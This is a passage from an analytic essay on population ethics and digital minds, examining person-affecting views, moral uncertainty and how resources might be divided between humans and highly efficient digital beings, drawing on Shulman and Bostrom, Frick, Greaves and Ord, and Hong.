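which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting perspective for this analysis and leaves the interests of possible future generations for separate work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, criticises the single-minded focus on people alive today.

On strict views, value is linear in resources only while extra years of life remain valuable to the same few people. After that, further resources add little value because these views, unlike the total view, don't count the welfare of the new people those resources could support.

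Copying is harder to classify because, as Shulman and Bostrom say, it may be unclear whether an exact copy of an existing mind is a new person or another instance of the original person. Suppose someone has ten copies made, and all eleven live for eighty years each. If the copies are new people, a strict view counts only the original's eighty years. If they are all the same person, it counts 880 years, and copying is as good a use of resources as life extension.

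The argument that being copied benefits the original rests on psychological connections. A copy made today has all the original's memories, intentions and character, so the original is as closely connected to the copy as to their own self tomorrow. If those connections are what matters in survival, as Parfit argued, the original has reason to care about the copy's future.

A person doesn't feel their copy's happiness, so someone in severe pain is no better off when a copy next door is having a wonderful day. The two will also soon have different friends and plans. It is therefore more natural to treat copies that live alongside the original as new people, at least if welfare consists of experiences. A copy that starts running only when the original dies is much closer to life extension, because it continues a life that would otherwise have ended.

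If welfare consists of getting what one wants, someone who wants a thousand copies of themselves to exist may also benefit when they do. Someone who wants a thousand great-grandchildren would benefit in the same way, so this benefit doesn't depend on the copies being the same person as the original.

### Once the new beings exist

Neutrality about creating people no longer applies once they exist. Frick quotes the philosopher David Heyd, who excludes future people from moral consideration when others decide whether to create them but accepts that they have full moral status afterwards.

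In the earlier example of ten people with 320 units, a strict view implies that no one should add ninety more people at their expense. If someone creates the ninety anyway, all hundred now count, and total welfare is highest when each has 3.2 units. On the same view, the original ten then have a reason to hand over nine tenths of what they have.

The change can also turn a benefit into a loss. Thomas compares three outcomes:

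| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam lives alone | 100 | – | – |
| All three exist | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| All three exist, Adam has less | 95 | 125 | 125 |

Creating Eve and Cain moves Adam from the first outcome to the second and gains him 5, so a person-affecting view favours it. Once they exist, moving to the third outcome takes 10 from Adam and gives the other two 20 each, so a person-affecting view that adds up their welfare favours that move too. If Adam makes both moves, he ends up 5 worse off than if he had stayed alone.

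The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes an argument of this kind against creating "posthumans", beings with greater moral status, power or capacity for well-being than humans. As Shulman and Bostrom present his argument, posthumans would have a dominant claim to scarce resources, and humans might have to transfer everything to them. Humans therefore have a reason, at least from their own point of view, not to create them.

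Avoiding an obligation in advance is normal. A couple may decide against a third child because they would have to share their income with it, and people often decline to make promises that would be a burden to keep. But Agar's argument only works if existing people would lose overall. If digital minds produced much more than they used, humans could give them a great deal and still be richer than before.

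Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the losses fell on humans not yet born, the decision to create the new beings would change which humans are born later. Those humans would not exist if people had decided differently, so on a strict view the decision doesn't harm them. Agar's argument is therefore strongest if the new beings would compete with people alive today.

### Future generations

Excluding people who are not yet born causes problems for strict views. Shulman and Bostrom note that on such views there is no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and there may be a reason not to if doing so leaves people alive now worse off. Greaves imagines two futures with the same number of people, none of whom exist yet. Everyone has a blissful life in one and a hellish life in the other. Presentism implies that the two futures are equally good.

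Parfit's non-identity problem shows that the difficulty remains even when someone will certainly be born. In Frick's version, a woman can have a moderately happy child now or a different, very happy child later, and waiting would not make her worse off. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to wait. But if she has a child now, that child is no worse off, since it could not have been born later. Presentism and necessitarianism both give her no reason to wait, because neither child exists yet and her choice determines which one will.

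Another attempt, actualism, counts only people who will actually live at some point. It fails here too, because if she has the first child, the second never lives and so doesn't count. Frick gives a worse case, in which someone must create either a person who will suffer agony for 25 years or a different person who will suffer it for 50. Under actualism, only the person they actually create counts, so whichever choice they make turns out to be wrong, and the other would have been right.

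Frick's own solution, in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), changes how well-being matters instead of whose well-being matters. Roughly, we have a reason to ensure that if a new person exists, their life goes well. We satisfy this by creating nobody, but not by creating someone miserable. Frick argues that his solution also explains why the woman should wait. Since she will have a child either way, she should have the one whose life will go better.

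In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise this account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones. *Against conditional beneficence* objects that Frick conflates two distinctions between kinds of reasons. Frick's argument does seem to have a gap, because someone could value happiness for the sake of the people who have it and still think that creating a happy person benefits that person. Frick discusses and rejects such a principle, which Parfit also considered.

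In *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions*, Tamras (2025) explains the asymmetry differently. A possible child's well-being is not by itself a reason to create the child, but it can enable, disable or strengthen other reasons, such as a couple's wish to raise a family. On this account, the number of happy people worth creating depends on how many such reasons there are, and more resources don't automatically create more of them.

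Conditional reasons make it important to leave future people enough resources to live well, but not to create more people. Extra resources for future people therefore bring diminishing returns, unless those resources are used to extend their lives.

Thomas points out that the asymmetry, taken alone, also makes it permissible to choose a future with no people over one with 10^20 flourishing lives. Frick replies that the asymmetry is compatible with a moral concern for humanity's survival, since humanity may have a value that does not derive from the happiness of each new person. That value could justify large sacrifices to prevent extinction. But a billion people could keep humanity going as well as a trillion could, so it gives little reason to use more resources to create more people.

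### Acting under moral uncertainty

Someone who doubts all these views still has to decide how to use resources. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) examine a method that multiplies the value each view assigns to an option by the probability that the view is correct, then adds the results.

This requires a common scale for the different views. On a natural scale, a benefit to an existing person is worth the same on the total view and on a strict view. If someone gives the total view a probability of 10 per cent and a strict view 90 per cent, existing people then count in full and newcomers count a tenth, which is the weighted view in the table above. Almost all of a large endowment goes to newcomers, even though the person is 90 per cent sure that they add nothing.

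The total view dominates because the amount at stake on it grows with the number of possible people, while on a strict view it depends only on what existing people can gain or lose. In an example from Greaves and Ord, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people per century. The present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives and saves 700 million in expectation, so it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the total view is more than about 1 per cent as likely as the strict view.

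The stakes are much higher in the second example, where people give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The total view now needs to be only about one hundred-millionth as likely as the strict view for the sacrifice to be worthwhile.

The method could even leave existing humans with nothing. Suppose new digital minds get 120 times as much welfare as humans from each unit of resources, as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration. If the total view has a probability above 1/120, spending a unit on the new minds has a higher expected value than even the best use of a unit on humans. The best plan would then give the new minds everything, including the resources that keep humans alive.

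Other methods give different answers. One is to follow the view that seems most likely, but when there are many views, the most likely one might have a probability of only 10 per cent. Someone following it could then choose an option that they are 90 per cent sure is much worse. Another method is to rescale the views so that each has equal influence. Greaves and Ord find that this makes it harder for the total view to dominate, though it still can under some versions of the method.

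They also ask whether these results refute the method, since nobody should set cats on fire because of a minute chance that doing so is enormously good. But they think an honest enquirer should probably give the total view and its close relatives a probability of at least 1 per cent, which makes reducing extinction risk more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even though a claim is unlikely. They are more troubled that even an arbitrarily small credence in the total view leads to something very close to the Repugnant Conclusion when the population is large enough, and they accept that this may be a reason to revise the method for extreme cases.

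Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if spending everything on super-beneficiaries would probably be better. They see this compromise as a way to hedge against moral error, respect different moral views and reduce conflict. How much to set aside depends partly on longevity, because on a strict view the amount would keep growing if existing people could live happily for thousands of years.

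## Whether humans lose the advantage of diminishing returns

If existing humans should have some resources set aside for them, diminishing returns suggest that they need very little. This holds only if humans cannot use further resources to create more people or live longer.

### Three policies

A super-beneficiary, in Shulman and Bostrom's terminology, is a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own welfare. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require that everyone else be sacrificed to them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could come close to this, for instance by living cheaply, running fast or having more intense pleasures than humans can. They compare three policies:

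- A: humans get all the resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

On the total view, they judge C to be about 99.99 per cent as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they think C may be 90 per cent or more as good as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. Both sides would then benefit from trading some chance of their favourite policy for a better chance of C.

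The 99.99 per cent follows from linearity, since super-beneficiaries who lose a ten-thousandth of the resources lose a ten-thousandth of the welfare. The 90 per cent is harder to justify. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they get it. Mathers guesses that they have diminishing returns in mind, but points out that Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* was more sceptical about them, since new technology might give humans resource-intensive ways to reach very high welfare. Both statements are tentative, so Mathers doesn't think they strictly contradict each other.

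### What the 90 per cent assumes

Suppose a fixed number of humans share whatever they get equally, and their welfare is logarithmic. Suppose also that the whole endowment would give each of them 10^D times the neutral level. Each person's welfare would then be D × ln 10. With a ten-thousandth of the endowment it would be (D − 4) × ln 10, so the fraction they keep is

(D − 4)/D = 1 − 4/D

They keep 90 per cent only if D is at least 40. The table compares this case with one where welfare levels off and one where humans can freely choose their population size or lifespan.

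| D | Fixed numbers, ln(c/c0) | Fixed numbers, 1 − c0/c | Numbers or years freely chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 50% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 67% | almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 22 | 82% | almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 90% | almost 100% | 0.01% |

Bostrom's estimates of how many lives the accessible universe could support suggest how large D might be. If ten billion people shared enough resources for 10^32 biological lives, each would have enough for 10^22 lives. D would be about 22, and they would keep 82 per cent. With the larger estimate of 10^52 simulated lives, D would be about 42 and they would keep just over 90 per cent, but only if humans could live on as few resources as simulated minds. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is about right if welfare is logarithmic and the larger estimate holds, and too low if human welfare levels off.

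In the last column, human welfare is proportional to resources, so the size of the endowment makes no difference.

### A tiny fraction can still be a vast amount

A ten-thousandth of the resources needed to support 10^32 lives could support 10^28, which is about 10^17 times the number of humans who have ever lived. If ten billion people used that share to extend their own lives, each could live for about 10^20 years. They would have 99.99 per cent less than policy A offered, but far more than anyone has today.

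The relative loss still matters when people choose whether to gamble. Suppose humans and super-beneficiaries will toss a coin between A and B unless they agree on C, and that humans get nothing under B. If humans' welfare is logarithmic, their numbers are fixed and D is 12, the coin toss is worth 50 per cent of A to them and C is worth 67 per cent, so they should accept C. If D is below 8, they should prefer the coin toss. If their welfare is linear in resources, they should refuse C whatever D is, because C gives them 0.01 per cent and the coin toss gives them an expected 50 per cent.

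The compromise therefore works best when one side is easy to satisfy. In an example from Forethought, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia, while total utilitarians get every other accessible galaxy. The total utilitarians would give up only one galaxy out of about 20 billion. But if both sides wanted as many galaxies as possible, each galaxy one side gained would be a loss to the other. Forethought expects little gain from trade in that case, unless both sides value the same use of the resources.

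### Do people stop wanting more for themselves?

Most self-interested wants are satiable, so further resources soon add little. Forethought considers whether great wealth would therefore make people more altruistic. In their model, a person's utility is f(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves, y is spending on others and f is concave. If f(x) is 100 × ln x, the person spends the first 100 units on themselves and everything beyond that on others. They therefore keep a tenth of 1,000 units, but only a ten-thousandth of a million.

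But insatiable wants need not be altruistic. Besides years of bliss and blissful copies of themselves, people might want to own more galaxies as collector's items, or to see more shrines to their own image. They might also want positional goods, such as a larger galactic art installation than their rival's. More resources for everyone wouldn't satisfy both rivals, since only one can have the larger installation.

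In Forethought's view, vast resources will go mostly to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, whether or not they are altruistic. This also affects when to strike a bargain, because people might settle today for things they soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they will already have those things, and anything more they want will be much harder to satisfy.

Billionaires provide some evidence about how people use their money when they can afford almost anything. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This giving figure is rough. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and Forethought assumes billionaires gave about a quarter of that because they hold about a quarter of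 the group's wealth. Forethought adds that giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of what billionaires spend, since they reinvest most of their income.

Billionaires' wealth has since grown to $20.1 trillion in March 2026, up $4 trillion in a year, according to Bernama's *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428* (2026). If giving had stayed at $50 billion, it would be 5 per cent of the return on $20.1 trillion. Fortune (2026) reports that American charitable giving reached a record in 2025 but grew more slowly than billionaire wealth, which rose by 16 per cent.

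According to Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026*, real estate and luxury assets make up only 1.7 per cent of the average billionaire's portfolio, while stakes in companies make up about 73 per cent. This suggests that the desire for houses, yachts and paintings can be satisfied, but not that altruism then takes over. Altrata lists philanthropy as an interest of 52 per cent of billionaires, yet most of the money stays invested, perhaps because its owners value control or expect to give later. One year's donations may understate what billionaires eventually give, since their average age is 71 and Fortune reports that bequests by Americans in general rose by nearly 17 per cent in 2025 after inflation.

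Nobody can yet buy a thousand extra years of life or a copy of themselves, so we can't learn from today's billionaires how much people would spend on them. Forethought considers the low rate of giving weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't raise the altruistic share, especially once technology offers more ways to spend money on oneself. On balance, it still expects a larger share of resources to go to altruistic ends in the future than now.

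### Why the next unit may not go to a human

The case for prioritizing the poor is also much weaker when the alternative to helping a poor human is creating a new mind. The following derivation is original to this report.

Suppose welfare is logarithmic for both kinds of mind. A human has a neutral level of ch and a digital mind has one of cd. If digital minds can be created freely, each unit of resources spent on them yields 1/(e × cd) units of welfare. Keeping one human on c units therefore changes total welfare by

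ln(c/ch) − c/(e × cd)

The first term is the human's welfare, and the second is the welfare of the digital minds that the same resources could have supported. The difference is largest when c = e × cd, where it equals

ln(e × cd/ch) − 1 = ln(cd/ch)

So keeping one human adds at most ln(cd/ch) to the total. This maximum is positive if digital minds need more resources than humans, in which case a maximiser would prefer humans. It is zero if both need the same, and negative if digital minds need less, however poor the human is.

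In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that supports one human supports 120 times as much digital life. Setting cd = ch/120 and measuring resources in units of ch gives these results for one human.

| Resources for the human | Human's welfare | Digital welfare forgone | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | −3.8 | 1 | −4.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 44 | −44 |
| 2.72 | 1 | 120 | −119 |
| 130 | 4.9 | 5,739 | −5,734 |

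The loss is smallest in the first row, but the human there lives far below the neutral level, on so little that they would probably die. The last row is roughly the American average in 2006, using Adhami and colleagues' estimate of the neutral level. Keeping one person at that standard would lower the total by more than 5,700 units.

Diminishing returns still favour giving more resources to the poorest human, but only up to 0.023 units. Beyond that, a new digital mind gains more. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, humans should hand over everything and perish once they are no longer useful to the super-beneficiaries.

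### What would protect humans

A rule against killing humans wouldn't be enough, because someone who maximised total welfare while obeying it would leave each human with the 0.023 units in the first row. A useful right would also have to guarantee resources.

Property rights might do this. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional. These theories often forbid taking other people's property to redistribute it. Mathers warns against relying on this too much. Contractualism, which bases morality on principles people could justify to one another, usually counts as deontological, but at least one published paper argues that it demands as much giving as utilitarianism.

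Another protection is to give existing people extra weight. If a human's welfare counts w times as much as a digital mind's, keeping that human adds at most

w × ln(w × cd/ch)

This is positive only if w is greater than ch/cd, which is 120 in the example. With a weight of 1,000, each human would get about 23 units and have a welfare of 3.1. Each would still get 23 units however much the endowment grew, because a larger endowment would support more digital minds without changing how much welfare each unit produces for them.

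A limit on the number of digital minds would restore humans' advantage from diminishing returns. With a trillion units of resources and a limit of a billion digital minds, each mind would have about 1,000 units. A human who also got 1,000 would have a welfare of 6.9, while the minds' combined welfare would fall by only about 1. Humans would then be well worth keeping, even to someone who cared only about total welfare. But the same resources could support 44 trillion digital minds at their best level, so the limit would give up more than 99.9 per cent of the attainable welfare.

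Reserving a share for humans requires giving up far less. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest three minimum levels. They consider the case for the first strongest and the case for the third weakest. The first is that everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them. The third is that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. The table compares the two numerical proposals with policy C, for ten billion people with D at 22.

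| Human share | Loss on the total view, at most | Human welfare kept, fixed numbers | Human welfare kept, numbers or years freely chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quadrillionth per person (0.001%) | 0.001% | 77% | 0.001% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 82% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 95% | 10% |

Raising humans' share of resources from 0.01 to 10 per cent adds only 13 percentage points to their welfare if their numbers and lifespans are fixed, but gives them a thousand times as much welfare if they aren't.

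Another possible defence of a larger share is that communities may favour their own members, as states already do more for their citizens than for poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution, because people have used similar reasoning to justify the oppression of many human groups. They also note that a digital mind working as someone's adviser or assistant may be more closely tied to that person than a human stranger on the other side of the world is.

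### One being or many

Mathers finds an ambiguity in the idea of a super-beneficiary, defined as an individual who turns resources into welfare more efficiently than any human. The first path to super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom list is the fast reproduction of digital minds. But copying a mind a million times doesn't make it gain more from each unit of resources, and a group of minds doesn't use resources more efficiently just because it is large. Mathers allows that the passage on copying may just be in the wrong part of the paper.

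The objection is correct, but because digital minds can be copied, they can be the better use of additional resources even if none of them is unusually efficient. Suppose a digital mind needs as many resources as a human, and a fixed number of humans already have 100 units each. Giving one more unit to a human adds 0.01 to total welfare, while using it to create new digital minds, each with the amount that produces the most welfare per unit, adds 0.37.

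The distinction also matters morally because some people compare individuals' claims one at a time and don't let small benefits to many outweigh a great loss to one. Suppose the energy that would give a human another forty years could instead give 4,800 digital minds one year each. The digital minds would gain more years in total, 4,800 to 40, but the human would have the strongest individual claim, since no digital mind would lose more than a year. If a single digital mind could live for 4,800 years on the same energy, its claim would be stronger than the human's whether benefits are added up or claims are compared one at a time.

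Such views don't always favour a human over many digital minds. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the choice is between giving a human one more month of life and giving each of ten digital minds another year. Each digital mind has more to gain than the human.

Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but not hard to imagine an enormous population. If he was right, the more credible threat to humans comes from many ordinary digital minds, and people who refuse to add up small claims have a reply to it.

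### Diminishing returns for whole groups

Another way to protect humans is to change how outcomes are ranked. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) starts from the judgement that replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries would be wrong, and looks for a ranking that is based only on welfare and consistent with that judgement.

Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much welfare. On the total and average views, replacing the human makes the world better, and repeating this until no humans are left makes it better still. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't change this, since the ten newcomers are all better off than the human they replace. Hong finds that strict person-affecting views can avoid this conclusion, but only by treating the two populations as incomparable.

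Hong's proposal applies a concave function g to the total welfare of each group, so that the value of an outcome is

g(welfare of super-beneficiaries) + g(welfare of humans)

Within each group, total welfare is still linear in resources. Diminishing returns now apply to the group as a whole, so creating more super-beneficiaries can't avoid them.

If g is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best human share is about 0.1 per cent. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, it is about 0.01 per cent. Hong notes that this is the division in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. If g is the logarithm, each group should get half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are. The agreement with policy C therefore depends on choosing a particular function and efficiency, so it gives little independent support to the 0.01 per cent figure.

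The proposal also needs a rule for what counts as a group. It gives the same ranking as the total view if everyone is in one group, and merely favours worse-off individuals if each individual is a separate group. Hong suggests the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare, such as humans and super-beneficiaries, but leaves the full theory for later work.

Creating new groups raises a further problem. Because g is concave, splitting a group with a welfare of 1,000 into two groups with 500 each raises the value of the outcome. Someone could apparently improve the world by oppressing bald people slightly, until they formed a separate group. To avoid this, Hong holds that populations with different groups are incomparable. But then the oppression doesn't make the world worse either, and the view doesn't determine whether creating the first super-beneficiaries would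 be good or bad. It provides clear guidance only on how to divide resources once both groups exist.

Hong accepts another awkward result, which arises in a world with a few extremely rich royals and an astronomically large population whose lives are barely worth living. The poor group may have so much total welfare that, if g is concave enough, adding one more royal with a fairly good life is better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the poor group. Hong thinks this result is worth accepting for the sake of human survival. Someone who doesn't start from Hong's conclusion about replacing humanity has much less reason to accept it.

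### Basic income when minds can copy themselves

Rapid copying would also strain ordinary welfare policies, long before anyone tried to maximise total welfare. Digital workers could push wages below what a human needs to survive. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a future where most humans may be idle and very poor, living on their savings.

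A universal basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, is a common proposal for such a future. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds have an equal claim to it, they could quickly become numerous enough to exhaust the money. For example, a fund might be able to pay eight billion humans 100 units a year each, when a human's neutral level is 1 unit. If there are also a thousand digital minds and their number doubles every month, then after 23 months there are about as many digital minds as humans, and an equal payment has fallen by about half. In the thirtieth month it falls below the human neutral level. Doubling the fund would delay this by only one month.

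At that point the digital minds would still be comfortable. If their neutral level is 1/120 of a unit, a payment that leaves a human at neutral gives each of them 120 times what it needs to reach neutral.

Mathers replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. Humans need more to live on than digital minds do, so they could likewise receive more.

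This is a good reply to the demand for equal payments, but it makes the fund last only a little longer while the number of digital minds keeps doubling. If the fund paid each human and each digital mind just enough to reach their own neutral level, it would run out in the thirty-seventh month instead of the thirtieth. If it paid for whatever gave the most life for the money, humans would do worse still, because Shulman and Bostrom note that the money for one more day of human life might support a digital mind for a year.

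To keep the payments going, a society would have to favour humans over digital minds with equal or greater need, or limit how many digital minds anyone could create. A human population might also outgrow a fixed fund, but only over generations. Bostrom and Shulman say in their later work that, with digital minds, a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run.

### Permits, bonds and votes

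Limiting reproduction conflicts with a freedom that most people value highly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans reproducing as easily as software, by pouring garden waste into a machine and getting a baby every few minutes. They think societies would probably restrict the machine's use, since a few irresponsible people could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. If such restrictions would be acceptable for humans, they may also be acceptable for digital minds.

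One option is to require anyone who creates a new mind to first post a bond large enough to meet its needs. With logarithmic welfare and a neutral level of 1/120 of a unit a year, a digital mind at its best level uses about 0.023 units a year. At a 5 per cent return, a bond of 0.45 units would support it indefinitely. The digital population could then grow only as fast as people set resources aside for it, and total welfare could still rise in proportion to those resources.

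A bond protects the welfare fund and the new minds, but not human wages or political influence. The other option Shulman and Bostrom mention, a quota of permits, could also limit the number of competing workers. On the total view, this protection sacrifices a lot of welfare, because it prevents people from creating minds they could afford to support. Shulman and Bostrom argue that society would also need to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers.

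Elections raise a similar problem, since a candidate's richest supporter could pay for a million identical voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Someone who made ten copies would have an eleventh of a vote, and so would each copy. This would remove the incentive to copy oneself for political gain, but it wouldn't settle how many votes to give digital minds that aren't copies of an existing voter.

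All these arrangements, including policy C, have to last after digital minds greatly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangements. This resembles designing children to be loyal to their parents, which many people would object to. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to chance. They also think designers might be able to make digital minds care about humans without causing the inner conflict that an engineered child might suffer.
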